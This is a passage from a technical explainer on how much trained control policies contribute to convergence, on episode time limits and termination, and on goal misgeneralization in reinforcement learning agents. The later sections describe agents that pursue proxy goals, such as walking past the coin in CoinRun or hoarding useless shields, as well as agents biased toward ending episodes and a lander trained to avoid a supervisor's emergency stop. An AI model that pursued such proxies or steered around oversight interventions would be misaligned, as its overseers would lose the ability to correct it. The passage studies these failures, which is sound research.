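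Memory can also help a policy succeed in a situation where it previously failed. Liu and colleagues used LocoFormer to control a robot on two legs with no ankle motors. The robot fell on its first attempt, but LocoFormer kept the earlier attempts in memory, and on the third the robot walked steadily and withstood pushes.

Memory complicates the tests from earlier sections. In the original room, shoving the agent to another cell was equivalent to starting it there. But a robot shoved mid-walk has a different memory from one that starts in the same pose with a blank memory, so the two can end up in different target sets. Testing only starting states with blank memory therefore measures only the part of the basin where memory is blank.

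A robot that returns to its old gait may not return to its old combined state either. When Kumar and colleagues had the A1 cross an oily plastic sheet, it succeeded in 90% of runs. In one run they analysed, the rhythm of its steps roughly recovered after a slip. But the torques settled slightly higher and the estimate ẑ stayed at its new value while the ground remained slippery, so the robot had resumed walking on a different limit cycle.

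### Does Flint's definition leave out learning?

The reviewer who called Flint's perturbation clause redundant objected more fundamentally that an agent must be able to steer any of a whole class of worlds towards an outcome, rather than just one particular world. It must do this without knowing in advance which world it is in, which requires learning. A definition based only on attractors would group AI systems with pandemics and runaway global warming, which also converge on certain outcomes but call for very different solutions.

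Adaptive policies provide a partial answer. Let each value of p stand for a world, and let m₀ be a blank memory. The reviewer's requirement is then that the basin contain (s, m₀, p) for every p in the class. Because m₀ is the same for every p, the agent starts without knowing which world it is in. The corridor agent meets this condition for two worlds, and LocoFormer comes close for a very large number of simulated bodies. Flint also seems to have wanted this kind of breadth. When a commenter proposed measuring an AI system's generality by the range of tasks it can solve, Flint added that it should solve each task in a reasonably broad range of environments.

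But a policy can have a basin that covers many worlds without learning anything. The coin-tossing policy eventually reaches the end of the corridor under both wirings, and the A1 policy that received no information about the dynamics succeeded in 62.4% of simulated tests.

A further test for learning could be whether a system reaches its target faster as it gains experience in the same world, and loses some of that gain when its memory is wiped. The cube-flipping policy passes, and the coin-tosser fails because it has no memory to wipe. Wiping the memory is a perturbation in Flint's sense, so the test fits his approach, although his definition doesn't include speed. The test might not separate systems exactly as the reviewer wants, because a population of bacteria that evolves resistance to a drug also improves with experience, and its genes act as the memory.

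The definition is harder to apply when the desired outcome differs between worlds. In the *RL²* mazes, one can still define the target set as all combinations in which the agent is at that maze's target. The slot machines have no physical state that changes, so only the policy's memory and choice of arms can converge. If the target set is "pulls the best arm", a policy that settles on an arm almost as good counts as a complete failure, even though it loses very little reward. A utility function, which the reviewer prefers, would reflect how small the loss is.

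## How much of the convergence is the policy's doing

A loop can have a wide basin of attraction even if its policy contributes nothing. A ball released anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, and it still gets there if someone moves it along the way. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint counts the ball and the valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. He then adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The target set and the basin stay the same, so releasing the ball in different places would not distinguish the two systems. The robot matters when a barrier blocks the ball, because it can lift the ball over.

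How much a policy contributes to convergence depends on the barriers. Suppose a ball starts at rest at a random position in a valley that is 20 metres wide and lowest in the middle. With no barrier, the ball always reaches the bottom. With a high wall 4 metres to the right of the lowest point, the ball can't reach the bottom on its own from the outermost 6 metres on that side, which is 30% of starts. With walls 1 metre away on both sides, it can't from 90% of starts. A robot that always gets the ball over any wall therefore raises the success rate by 0, 30 or 90 percentage points in these three cases.

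The robot also introduces new weaknesses. Flint points out that a single flipped bit in its memory could disable it, and that a changed sign in its code could make it take the ball to the highest point instead.

### Walking without a controller

In some robots, the body's mechanics produce much of the convergence, as the shape of a valley brings a ball to the bottom. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope powered by gravity. It has stiff legs, a hinge at the hip and curved feet. Small motors lift each foot so that it doesn't scrape the ground as it swings forward, but no controller generates the gait.

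On a 2.5% slope, the machine settled into a steady walk at 0.46 metres per second a few steps after someone started it by hand. McGeer calculated step-to-step eigenvalues of 0.70, −0.05 and −0.83, all below one in magnitude, so the gait is a stable limit cycle. The deviation that decays most slowly reverses direction at every step and takes about 12 steps to shrink to a tenth of its original size.

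Passive walkers can recover from large deviations in some parts of their motion but only small ones in others. In McGeer's calculations, the swinging leg could start at any speed from below zero to more than 150% of normal, but many walkers fell if the speed of the standing leg was wrong by more than a few percent. A typical walker could withstand a push at the hip about a quarter as strong as the push needed to topple it when it stood with its legs locked apart. Among stronger pushes, ranges that it survived alternated with ranges that made it fall. Walkers that recovered slowly from small deviations sometimes withstood stronger pushes than those that recovered quickly.

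Passive walkers also use little energy. Efficiency is usually measured by the cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance travelled. For a machine powered by gravity, this equals the slope, so McGeer's walker has a value of about 0.025. *Supporting Online Material for Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) describes three robots that add power to passive designs to walk on level ground. One, built at Cornell, weighed 12.7 kilograms and ran on 11 watts. Its cost of transport was 0.2, about the same as a human's. An earlier draft, *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (2004), estimates 3.2 for Honda's humanoid Asimo from its weight, speed and battery capacity.

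Efficiency and simple control don't guarantee a wide basin. Even at its best, the Cornell robot walked successfully after only about 30% of launches, mostly because the person launching it hadn't matched the right starting conditions. Energy use also doesn't show how much a policy contributes. The robot that Tedrake and his co-authors trained is also based on a passive walker, but its cost of transport is 10.5, which Collins and colleagues attribute largely to its powerful onboard computer and low speed.

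### Comparing a policy with a null policy

A more direct way to measure a policy's contribution is to replace it and compare the behaviour. The learning robot allows this comparison because its controller's output was zero in every state before training. The robot's body alone produced a stable gait on a ramp, but the robot needed the trained policy to keep walking on level ground.

Let p be the probability of reaching the target set under the trained policy, and p₀ the probability under a null policy, such as taking no action or acting at random. Both use the same starts, disturbances and time limit. The policy's contribution can be expressed as the difference p − p₀ or as the log ratio log₂(p/p₀), which rises by one bit each time p doubles.

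Suppose a robot with broad feet has to be upright ten seconds after a shove. It succeeds in 95% of trials under its trained policy. If its motors hold still, the feet alone keep it upright in 60%. If the motors receive random commands, the robot usually trips itself and succeeds in only 2%.

| Null policy | p₀ | p − p₀ | log₂(p/p₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.66 bits |
| Random actions | 0.02 | 0.93 | 5.6 bits |

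The trained policy is the same in both rows, so there is no single number of bits that belongs to the policy itself.

The log ratio is also a poor measure of reliability. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.999 would cut the number of falls by a factor of 50 but add only 0.07 bits. If the null policy never succeeds, the log ratio is infinite, but a finite test can only give a lower bound. For example, if the null policy has no successes in 1,000 trials, p₀ is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. With p = 0.95, the trained policy then contributes at least 8.3 bits.

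In the 5×5 room, the policy's contribution depends on both the baseline agent and the definition of success. The policy reaches the top-right corner from all 25 cells. An agent that never moves is in the corner only if it starts there, so p₀ is 1/25 and the policy contributes 4.6 bits. An agent that always chooses "up" succeeds from the five cells in the last column, so the policy contributes only 2.3 bits against that baseline. An agent that chooses all four directions with equal probability eventually visits the corner from every cell, but in the long run it spends only 1/25 of its time there. Compared with this agent, the policy contributes nothing if success means ever visiting the corner, and 4.6 bits if it means being there at a given late time.

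The best null policy depends on the question. Taking no action shows what the body and environment do by themselves, so Young and Pugeault used it to check where the chaos in their walkers came from. Random actions show whether the policy's choice of actions matters. To test whether an agent responds to a coin, experimenters can instead keep the policy and make the coin invisible.

"No action" can mean several things. In the learning robot, an output of zero made the motors hold the ankles at a neutral angle, which Tedrake and colleagues relied on to imitate a passive walker. Cutting the power would have been a different null policy and might have produced a different result.

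### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

The log ratio resembles a measure that AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Yudkowsky's measure starts from a ranking of all possible outcomes by preference. If q is the share of outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, the optimization power is log₂(1/q) bits. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits.

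The share can be calculated by counting outcomes, but Yudkowsky says it should reflect how likely they are without optimization. If the target for the ball in the valley is the lowest centimetre of the 20 metres, counting positions gives a share of 1/2,000, so a ball that rolls there scores 11 bits. If the comparison includes gravity, the ball was bound to end up there, and it scores zero.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this comparison explicit by using a default distribution, which describes the outcomes expected if one doesn't act or takes some default action. It then averages the optimization power over the outcomes that an action can have. Applied to a target set, with only two ranks, a success scores log₂(1/p₀) and a failure scores zero, so the average for a policy is

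p · log₂(1/p₀).

For the invented robot, the average is 0.70 bits against no action and 5.4 bits against random actions, close to the log ratios of 0.66 and 5.6. The two measures agree exactly when p = 1. One drawback of the average is that the null policy of taking no action scores 0.44 bits against itself, because its successes count too, whereas its log ratio is zero.

In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter objects that an observer who understood a system completely would never call it an optimizer, since its results would no longer be surprising. This objection is weaker for a trained policy, because p₀ is the success rate of a null policy in actual runs and doesn't depend on what the observer knows. Another commenter says that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so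 its score depends on what the default includes. This problem remains for trained policies, as the two rows of the robot table show.

Flint contrasts his emphasis on robustness with Yudkowsky's emphasis on improbable outcomes. Measuring p and p₀ under the same pushes and barriers accounts for both.

### How much the body contributes at each step

Robotics researchers use the term "morphological computation" for work done by a robot's body and surroundings that its controller would otherwise have to do. Zahedi and Ay (2013), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation*, measure it over a single time step. Let W be the current state of the world, including the robot's body, A the action and W′ the next state. If the action alone determined what happened next, knowing W as well wouldn't improve a prediction of W′. The measure is the amount by which it does improve the prediction,

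I(W′; W | A) = Σ p(w, a, w′) log₂[p(w′|w, a) / p(w′|a)],

where the sum covers all combinations of states and actions. This quantity is called conditional mutual information. *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* (2015) applies it to simulated hopping.

Three lamps illustrate how it works. Each lamp is on half the time, and someone chooses between two actions by tossing a coin:

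| Switch | Next state of the lamp | I(W′; W \| A) | Unique information from W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | Same as before | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Separate "on" and "off" positions | Set by the action | 0 | 0 |
| Button that reverses the lamp | Depends on both | 1 bit | 0 |

In the last row, neither the lamp's current state nor the action alone predicts the next state, but together they determine it. Such information is called synergistic. Conditional mutual information counts all of it as the world's contribution, so *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop* (2015) proposes counting only the unique information, which W provides and A doesn't.

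Both measures can mislead when a policy chooses the actions. Suppose the switch is broken and a policy presses "on" whenever the lamp is on and "off" whenever it is off. The action then predicts the lamp perfectly, so both measures score the world at zero, even though the switch does nothing. Mutual information measures correlation rather than causation, as the 2015 work on information decomposition acknowledges. Choosing the actions at random, which amounts to running a null policy, reveals that the switch is broken.

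A one-step measure also doesn't show where the loop will end up. On level ground, the learning robot's next posture probably depends mostly on its current posture and momentum, so the body would score highly. But the ankles restore the energy lost at each footfall, and without that small contribution the robot stops walking.

### Why the credit need not add up

The learning robot's body and policy were also fitted to each other. Its designers shaped the feet so that it could walk passively, and the reward used the downhill gait as the target. According to Tedrake and colleagues, the passive design greatly increased the number of policies that could produce stable walking. It also let them control a body with nine degrees of freedom using a policy with a single output. The policy would probably be useless on an ordinary humanoid.

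Invented success rates for such a pair show the problem:

| Body | Null policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary body | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Body designed for walking | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Removing the trained policy from the successful combination lowers the success rate by 0.85, removing the special body lowers it by 0.90, and removing both lowers it by 0.93. The first two drops add up to 1.75 because most of the improvement requires both the policy and the body, so it is counted once in each drop.

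The Shapley value, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up by averaging each part's contribution over the order in which the parts are introduced. The policy adds 0.03 if introduced first and 0.85 if introduced second, for an average of 0.44. The body's average is 0.49, which brings the total to the full 0.93. But this is a convention for dividing the joint effect, and the result still depends on the ordinary body and null policy chosen for comparison.

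Flint argues that asking which part of a system does the optimizing often has no answer, just as asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting has none. His example is a person trying to make money, who would fail without a working liver. If we tested parts only by removing them, we would credit the liver with much of the optimizing. The same could happen with a robot's battery.

Replacing the policy is still informative, but only about how much the success rate changes with the body and environment held fixed. Retargeting adds evidence about steering, since changing the robot's code can send Flint's ball to the top of the valley, while no comparable change to the robot's battery would.

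### Comparing basins with and without the policy

If the starts come from a distribution of likely perturbations, p and p₀ are estimates of basin stability for two loops that share the same dynamics f but have different policies. A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Define the target set, the success test and the time limit before running either policy.
2. Draw a set of starts, barriers and pushes, and save it.
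3. Run both policies on every case in the set.
4. Count the cases in which both succeed, only the trained policy succeeds, only the null policy succeeds, or neither does.

The success test needs care because the null policy may have a different target set. When the learning robot failed to walk, it usually ended up standing still instead of falling. A test that checked only for falls would therefore give the null policy a high score on level ground, even though the robot wasn't walking.

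The room provides an example with barriers. The null policy here always chooses "up":

| Layout | Starts that reach the corner, trained policy | Starts that reach the corner, null policy | p − p₀ | log₂(p/p₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 25 | 5 | 0.80 | 2.3 bits |
| Barrier to the right of the centre cell | 22 | 5 | 0.68 | 2.1 bits |
| Barrier just below the corner | 5 | 1 | 0.16 | 2.3 bits |

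The log ratio is the same in the first and last rows, although the trained policy's basin is four-fifths smaller in the last. Reporting both success rates makes this difference visible.

Counting gains and losses separately can also reveal harm. In the earlier example with a faulty table entry in the middle of the last column, the policy reaches the corner from 10 cells and the null policy from 5. This net gain of five cells consists of eight gained and three lost, and going up would have worked from those three.

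When a push comes in the middle of a run, a robot under the null policy may already be on the ground. The tester can avoid this by running the trained policy up to the push, saving the state just after it, and continuing from that state once with each policy. This measures how much the trained policy contributes to the recovery itself. The tester also needs to try several sizes of push, because McGeer's alternating ranges mean that the first push to cause a fall may not mark the edge of the basin.

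## Time limits, episode endings and behaviour after the training horizon

Engineers usually stop a training episode after a few hundred or a few thousand steps and start a new one, partly because fresh starts expose the policy to more varied states. But a robot trained this way may have to walk for hours when it is used. How the training algorithm handles the stop can change what the policy converges on, and short episodes may leave out states that matter later.

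### Termination and truncation

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software library for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. A termination happens when the episode reaches a state that ends the task, such as a robot falling or an agent taking a coin. A truncation depends only on the time limit, and the episode could otherwise have continued.

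Whether an episode is terminated or truncated affects the value of a state, which is the expected return from that state onwards. No more reward can be earned after a termination, so the value of what follows is zero, whereas after a truncation more reward would have come. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the race ends there, a car can cross the line on a path that would make it crash just afterwards. If the last lap is only a convenient place to stop the episode, the policy should drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

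### How a cut-off corrupts learned values

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and never falls, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it can walk indefinitely, its state has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If only ten steps remain, the same state has a value of (1 − 0.99¹⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about 9.6. A policy that observes only the robot's body receives the same input in both cases.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain what this does to training. Many algorithms keep an estimate v(s) of each state's value. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, they move v(s) towards

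r + γv(s′),

a procedure called bootstrapping because it improves one estimate with the help of another. At a real ending they move v(s) towards r alone. If the program does the same at a cut-off, it pulls the estimate for one state towards two different numbers, and the estimate settles somewhere in between.

Suppose all the walking robot's states look alike and every episode lasts T steps. One update in T then leaves out future reward, so the value estimate settles where v = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)v. This gives 91 for episodes of 1,000 steps, 67 for 200 and 34 for 50, although the true value is 100 in each case. An equal error in every state would do little harm, since the policy depends on comparisons between states. In practice, the estimate falls most for the states the robot tends to be in when time runs out, and training can steer the policy away from them for no good reason.

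The problem can get worse as the policy improves, because more episodes then last until the cut-off. Pardo and colleagues saw this with PPO, a common training algorithm. On some tasks, standard PPO at first performed as well as a version that was given the time remaining in each episode, but it later stopped improving.

### Two remedies

If the time limit is part of the task, the policy can receive the remaining time as an extra input. If the limit is only a convenience, the algorithm can keep bootstrapping at the cut-off and use the reward r alone as the target only at real endings.

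Pardo and colleagues compared these options on a small grid with two goals. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the top-right cell and 20 for reaching the bottom-left cell. Each move gives a reward of -1, and standing still gives 0. The episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal.

| Treatment of the three-step limit | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|
| A real ending, time left unknown | Head for the nearest goal, even if it is out of reach |
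| A real ending, time left known | Go to the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| A cut-off, with bootstrapping | Always head for the goal that pays 50 |

All three rows use the same grid and rewards. Only the treatment of the time limit differs, and it determines which states the agent converges on.

Pardo and colleagues also tested the first remedy, giving the policy the time left as an input, on 19 simulated control tasks. It improved PPO on several of them, especially without discounting, where ordinary PPO often collapsed. In one task, a one-legged robot called Hopper earns reward for moving forward and for staying up. Without discounting, ordinary PPO sometimes learned to keep Hopper standing in place. With the time left as an input and a limit of 300 steps, Hopper learned to leap forward at the last moment, gaining distance even though it would fall after the episode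 ended.

That policy solves the 300-step task well but is poorly suited to continuous hopping. Because its actions also depend on the clock, Hopper's posture alone no longer determines what happens next. After 300 steps, the clock input would take values that never occurred in training. An engineer could hold the input at "300 steps left" to avoid triggering the final leap, but would have to test whether the policy then keeps hopping.

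To test the second remedy, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and a two-legged walker in episodes of at most 300 steps and tested them for up to a million. Bootstrapping at the cut-off gave clearly better scores than ordinary PPO. But these scores discount later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so everything after step 300 carries less than 5% of the weight, which makes them weak evidence of endurance. Hopper provided better evidence when, trained with bootstrapping in 200-step episodes, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Policies were trained in 50-step episodes and tested for 1,000 steps, and the one trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the one without.

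*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in the field. That ranking is debatable, since the same survey cites a study of 250,000 trained agents in which three other choices explained most of the variation. Bootstrapping also doesn't suit every task. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot receives its task reward only at the end of the episode, and removing bootstrapping made training more stable. Following a velocity command, which has no natural end, does need bootstrapping.

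Episodes can also run past the nominal limit, so that later rewards are observed instead of estimated. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how many extra steps are needed. If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, stopping k steps after the limit omits at most r_max·γᵏ/(1 − γ) of the return from any state before the limit. With r_max = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, 459 extra steps bring this bound below 1.

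### Endings that look like targets

Episode endings can also mislead someone who is only observing a trained policy. Suppose that touching the coin in the centre of the 5×5 room ends the episode. The policy still moves right and then up, but episodes from 3 of the 25 starting positions now end at the coin. A tester who recorded only final positions would report two target sets.

Comparing the trained policy with a null policy that moves at random makes the mistake obvious. The random agent eventually touches the coin from every starting cell, so without a time limit all 25 of its runs end there. Its final positions make it look far more reliable at fetching coins than the trained agent. The tester can avoid this by letting the simulation continue after the agent touches the coin. The trained agent then walks on to the corner, and the random one wanders off.

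The same applies to crashes and falls. *ReBound* (2026), a study of simulated driving, points out that if a collision ends the episode, the learned value counts rewards only up to the first collision. Training then doesn't reward the policy for ending up in a position from which it could drive on. A test that also stops at the first collision doesn't show whether the car would have recovered or stayed against the wall.

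### Ending an episode to escape a penalty

Designers often give an agent a small penalty per step so that it finishes quickly. If the episode can end in more than one way, this penalty may lead the agent to end it without reaching the goal. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, and a pit one step away ends the episode with no extra penalty. From n steps away, going to the goal gives a total reward of 10 − n, and jumping into the pit gives −1. The pit is the better choice whenever the goal is more than 11 steps away. Adding a penalty of 5 for falling in moves that boundary to 16 steps but doesn't remove it.

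*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) derives the general result that idealized agents seek death if rewards are negative and avoid it if rewards are positive. *DERAIL* (2020) turns this into a test for learning algorithms. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward is +1 per step in one version of the task and −1 in the other, so ending the episode early is correct only in the second. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending episodes early therefore passes only that version.

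Such biases arise in imitation learning, where the reward comes from a network that scores how closely the agent's behaviour resembles an expert's. Depending on the formula the designer chooses, these rewards can be all positive or all negative. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with positive rewards failed to learn any of the tasks and always stayed until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end the episode early. On a task with several possible endings, they produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than a formula that allowed both positive and negative rewards, so episode length alone would have made the less successful agents look faster.

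Agents can also converge on avoiding an ending. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied a simulated lunar lander with a supervisor who presses an emergency stop if the lander descends too fast near the ground. An existing method that trains only to avoid such stops produced landers that stayed away from the ground, because the supervisor's signal ruled out bad landings but gave no reason to land. The lander did land when Pronovost and colleagues added a penalty for departing from an earlier, imperfect policy for the task. In tests that varied the delay before the stop, success rates with this penalty were at least 99% at every delay. Without it, they were 62% with no delay and 1–2% at the two longest delays.

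### When the monsters run out

Even when episode endings are handled correctly, training on short episodes can leave a policy with no practice in situations that arise later. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, built a 14×14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent receives a reward of +1 for collecting an apple and −1 if a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is therefore to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

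They trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length and at least 3 billion steps per run. They then discarded the best and worst run for each length and tested every remaining agent on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always favours shields does well in short training episodes. In the longer tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters. Those trained on 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields that were no longer useful, and they picked up fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes. They still collected some apples, so their preference for shields was partial. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

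Bootstrapping at step 25 probably wouldn't fix this by itself, because it relies on an estimate of future rewards, and the 25-step agents had hardly any experience of a grid without monsters to learn that estimate from. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states when short episodes limit exploration. Here, that could mean starting some episodes with no monsters.

Training without episodes also has risks. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent that chops trees for reward in a world that never resets. Trees grow back faster when more are standing, and almost never when none are left. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down all the trees in nearly every copy of the world, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

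### Slow drift and long memories

Drift is harder to notice than a change of scene because its effects take a long time to show. If a balanced cart creeps sideways at 5 millimetres per second, it is 10 centimetres from the centre after 20 seconds and reaches a 20-centimetre limit after 40, so the policy would pass a 20-second test. The drift is harmless if the policy can turn the cart round near the limit, but a policy trained in short episodes that start at the centre may have had little practice there.

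The physical run in which Xu and Tran's cart drifted off the track may be an example, since it lasted longer than the 19.5 seconds of balance required in training. But their model also left out friction, which could explain the failure just as well. Because these causes overlap, it is hard to find measurements of failures caused by duration alone.

Robots that follow a planned path can also drift because of errors in their estimate of their own position. In *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), a humanoid learned to dance in episodes of 500 steps. The position error rose in only one training run, to 0.53 metres, when the developers simulated drift in the position estimate. The project counts an episode as a success if it lasts until the time limit, so a robot half a metre out of place could still count as successful. Because the developers imposed the drift, the result doesn't show how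 quickly it would build up during a long performance.

A recurrent memory can drift too. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which uses episodes of up to 1,000 steps, warns that a tiny change in a recurrent network's parameters can alter its memory by an amount that grows exponentially with history length. For example, a difference that grows by 1% per step is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. The paper therefore uses a much smaller learning rate for the memory network. Small errors in the memory could grow in the same way during a long run, unless the network damps them.

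Measurements of the *RL²* maze agent show a milder case. In episodes beyond the two it had in training, the agent still found the target but took slightly longer routes than in the second episode, so it benefited less from its earlier search.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can keep to a time limit after it is removed. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) considers models that earn reward only if they finish an answer within a fixed number of tokens (word fragments produced one at a time). This penalizes longer answers, which encourages the models to stop near the old limit at test time, even when a harder problem needs more work.

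### What a finite test can establish

Let τ be the step at which a run first fails. *LongForcing* (2026), a study of drift in generated video, writes the failures that a longer test would add as

P(τ ≤ H₂) − P(τ ≤ H₁) = P(H₁ < τ ≤ H₂),

where H₁ and H₂ are the lengths of the shorter and the longer test. A test of H₁ steps contains no direct information about the right-hand side, however often someone repeats it. Five thousand runs of 200 steps add up to a million steps, as many as Hopper's long run, but none of them includes step 201.

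Extrapolating beyond the test requires an assumption about how the risk changes. If Hopper's risk of falling is the same at every step and it goes a million steps without a fall, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3 in a million per step. Its chance of getting through another million steps without falling could still be as low as 5%. Drift and a deteriorating memory make the risk grow with time, so the bound doesn't hold when either is present.

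A finite run can show what a policy will do indefinitely if the policy and its environment are deterministic and return to exactly the same state, because everything after that must repeat. The room has only 25 cells, so this happens within 25 steps. The state has to include any memory or clock that the policy uses. A robot's state almost never repeats exactly, but a proof that its trajectories can't leave a certain region also holds indefinitely, as long as the model behind it is accurate.

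If random disturbances give a robot even a very small constant risk of falling, it is certain to fall eventually. This applies even to the sturdier of Talele and Byl's two walkers under repeated pushes, so over unlimited time its only target set is the fallen state. For a robot that has to work an eight-hour shift, the share of eight-hour runs it completes without falling is a more useful measure.

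## Agents that competently reach the wrong thing

The agents kept their skill but went on gathering shields after the monsters had gone, when shields were useless. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts competently outside its training conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced what they believe were the first explicit demonstrations of this failure in trained agents. They say an agent trained on a reward function R misgeneralizes if, in changed conditions, it still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different function, R′. Any policy is optimal for a reward function that rewards exactly what the policy does, so they count R′ only if describing the agent as pursuing it helps to predict what the agent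 will do. The network doesn't have to represent R′ explicitly.

Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. They provisionally take this to mean that it could learn to do so with much less training than an agent starting from scratch. Otherwise, they would call the failure a lack of capability.

The definition also implies that R′ and R agreed closely enough in training for the agent to do well. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make this precise for a single level θ, meaning one particular layout of the environment. Let V^R(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in that level under R. The level is "non-distinguishing" if

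argmax_π V^R′(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ),

which means that every policy that is optimal for the proxy R′ is also optimal for R. Training on such levels never discourages perfect pursuit of the proxy. In the 5×5 room with the coin in the top-right corner, every shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the coin. With the coin in the centre, some shortest routes to the corner miss it, so the level can tell the two goals apart.

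### How it differs from other failures

| Failure | Behaviour | Score on the reward function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of competence | Stuck or incoherent | Low | An agent that can't cope with a change in image contrast |
| Badly specified reward | Competent | High | An agent that jumps into a pit to escape a penalty per step |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competent | Low in the new conditions | The room agent after someone moves the coin |

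In the first example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues corrupted an agent's view of a game in this way to show a loss of competence.

The same behaviour, even from an identical policy table, can belong in either of the other two rows. The room's designer rewarded touching the coin, so the agent earns nothing when it walks to an empty corner, and the failure is goal misgeneralization. If the designer had rewarded reaching the corner instead, the agent would earn full reward for the same walk, and the error would be in the reward function.

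Outside the training conditions, one might expect most agents to behave erratically instead of pursuing anything. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents that they had trained to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. They put each agent in new mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs that 24 objects can form, and ran 100 episodes per pair. They then gave each object a score for each agent, so that the predicted probability of choosing object A over object B was

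1/(1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although training had never required them to choose between most of these pairs.

Three tasks show how such preferences can go wrong:

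| Task | Start states in testing | Obstacles overcome | Revealed target | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Left-hand end of a new level, with the coin in a random place | Monsters and other hazards | Right-hand end of the level | The coin |
| Keys and chests | A new maze with twice as many keys as chests | The maze's walls | All the keys collected, with some chests opened | Every chest opened |
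| Following a partner | A new landscape with a partner that takes the wrong route | Barriers in the landscape | Wherever the partner goes | Coloured spheres visited in the right order |

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. A program generates each level. The agent starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. Only the coin gives a reward. The level ends when the agent gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

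Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. It chose each action from the current image alone. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still avoided hazards competently. It sometimes ran into the coin, but often missed it and continued to the right-hand end. Randomly placing the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this failure less common.

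#### Getting the coin by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, as the agent in the 5×5 room did. To find out how often this happens in CoinRun, Koch and colleagues used a baseline that estimates how often an equally skilled agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible to it.

Even the agent trained only on end-of-level coins missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the visible coin seems to have affected its behaviour somewhat. Saying that the agent ignored the coin is slightly too strong.

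Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only 3.6 percentage points more than the 55.50% achieved by a program that chose randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. With so many levels, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the agent could have gained it just by surviving longer, because the program didn't try to avoid hazards. The invisible-coin baseline doesn't have this problem, since it keeps the agent's ability to survive.

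Armstrong and colleagues also tested an agent that used their proprietary method for choosing between possible goals. After a person indicated that the coin was the right goal, this agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The success rates for moving right at random and deliberately pursuing the coin differed by only about 16 percentage points, so success rates alone are a weak guide to an agent's goal.

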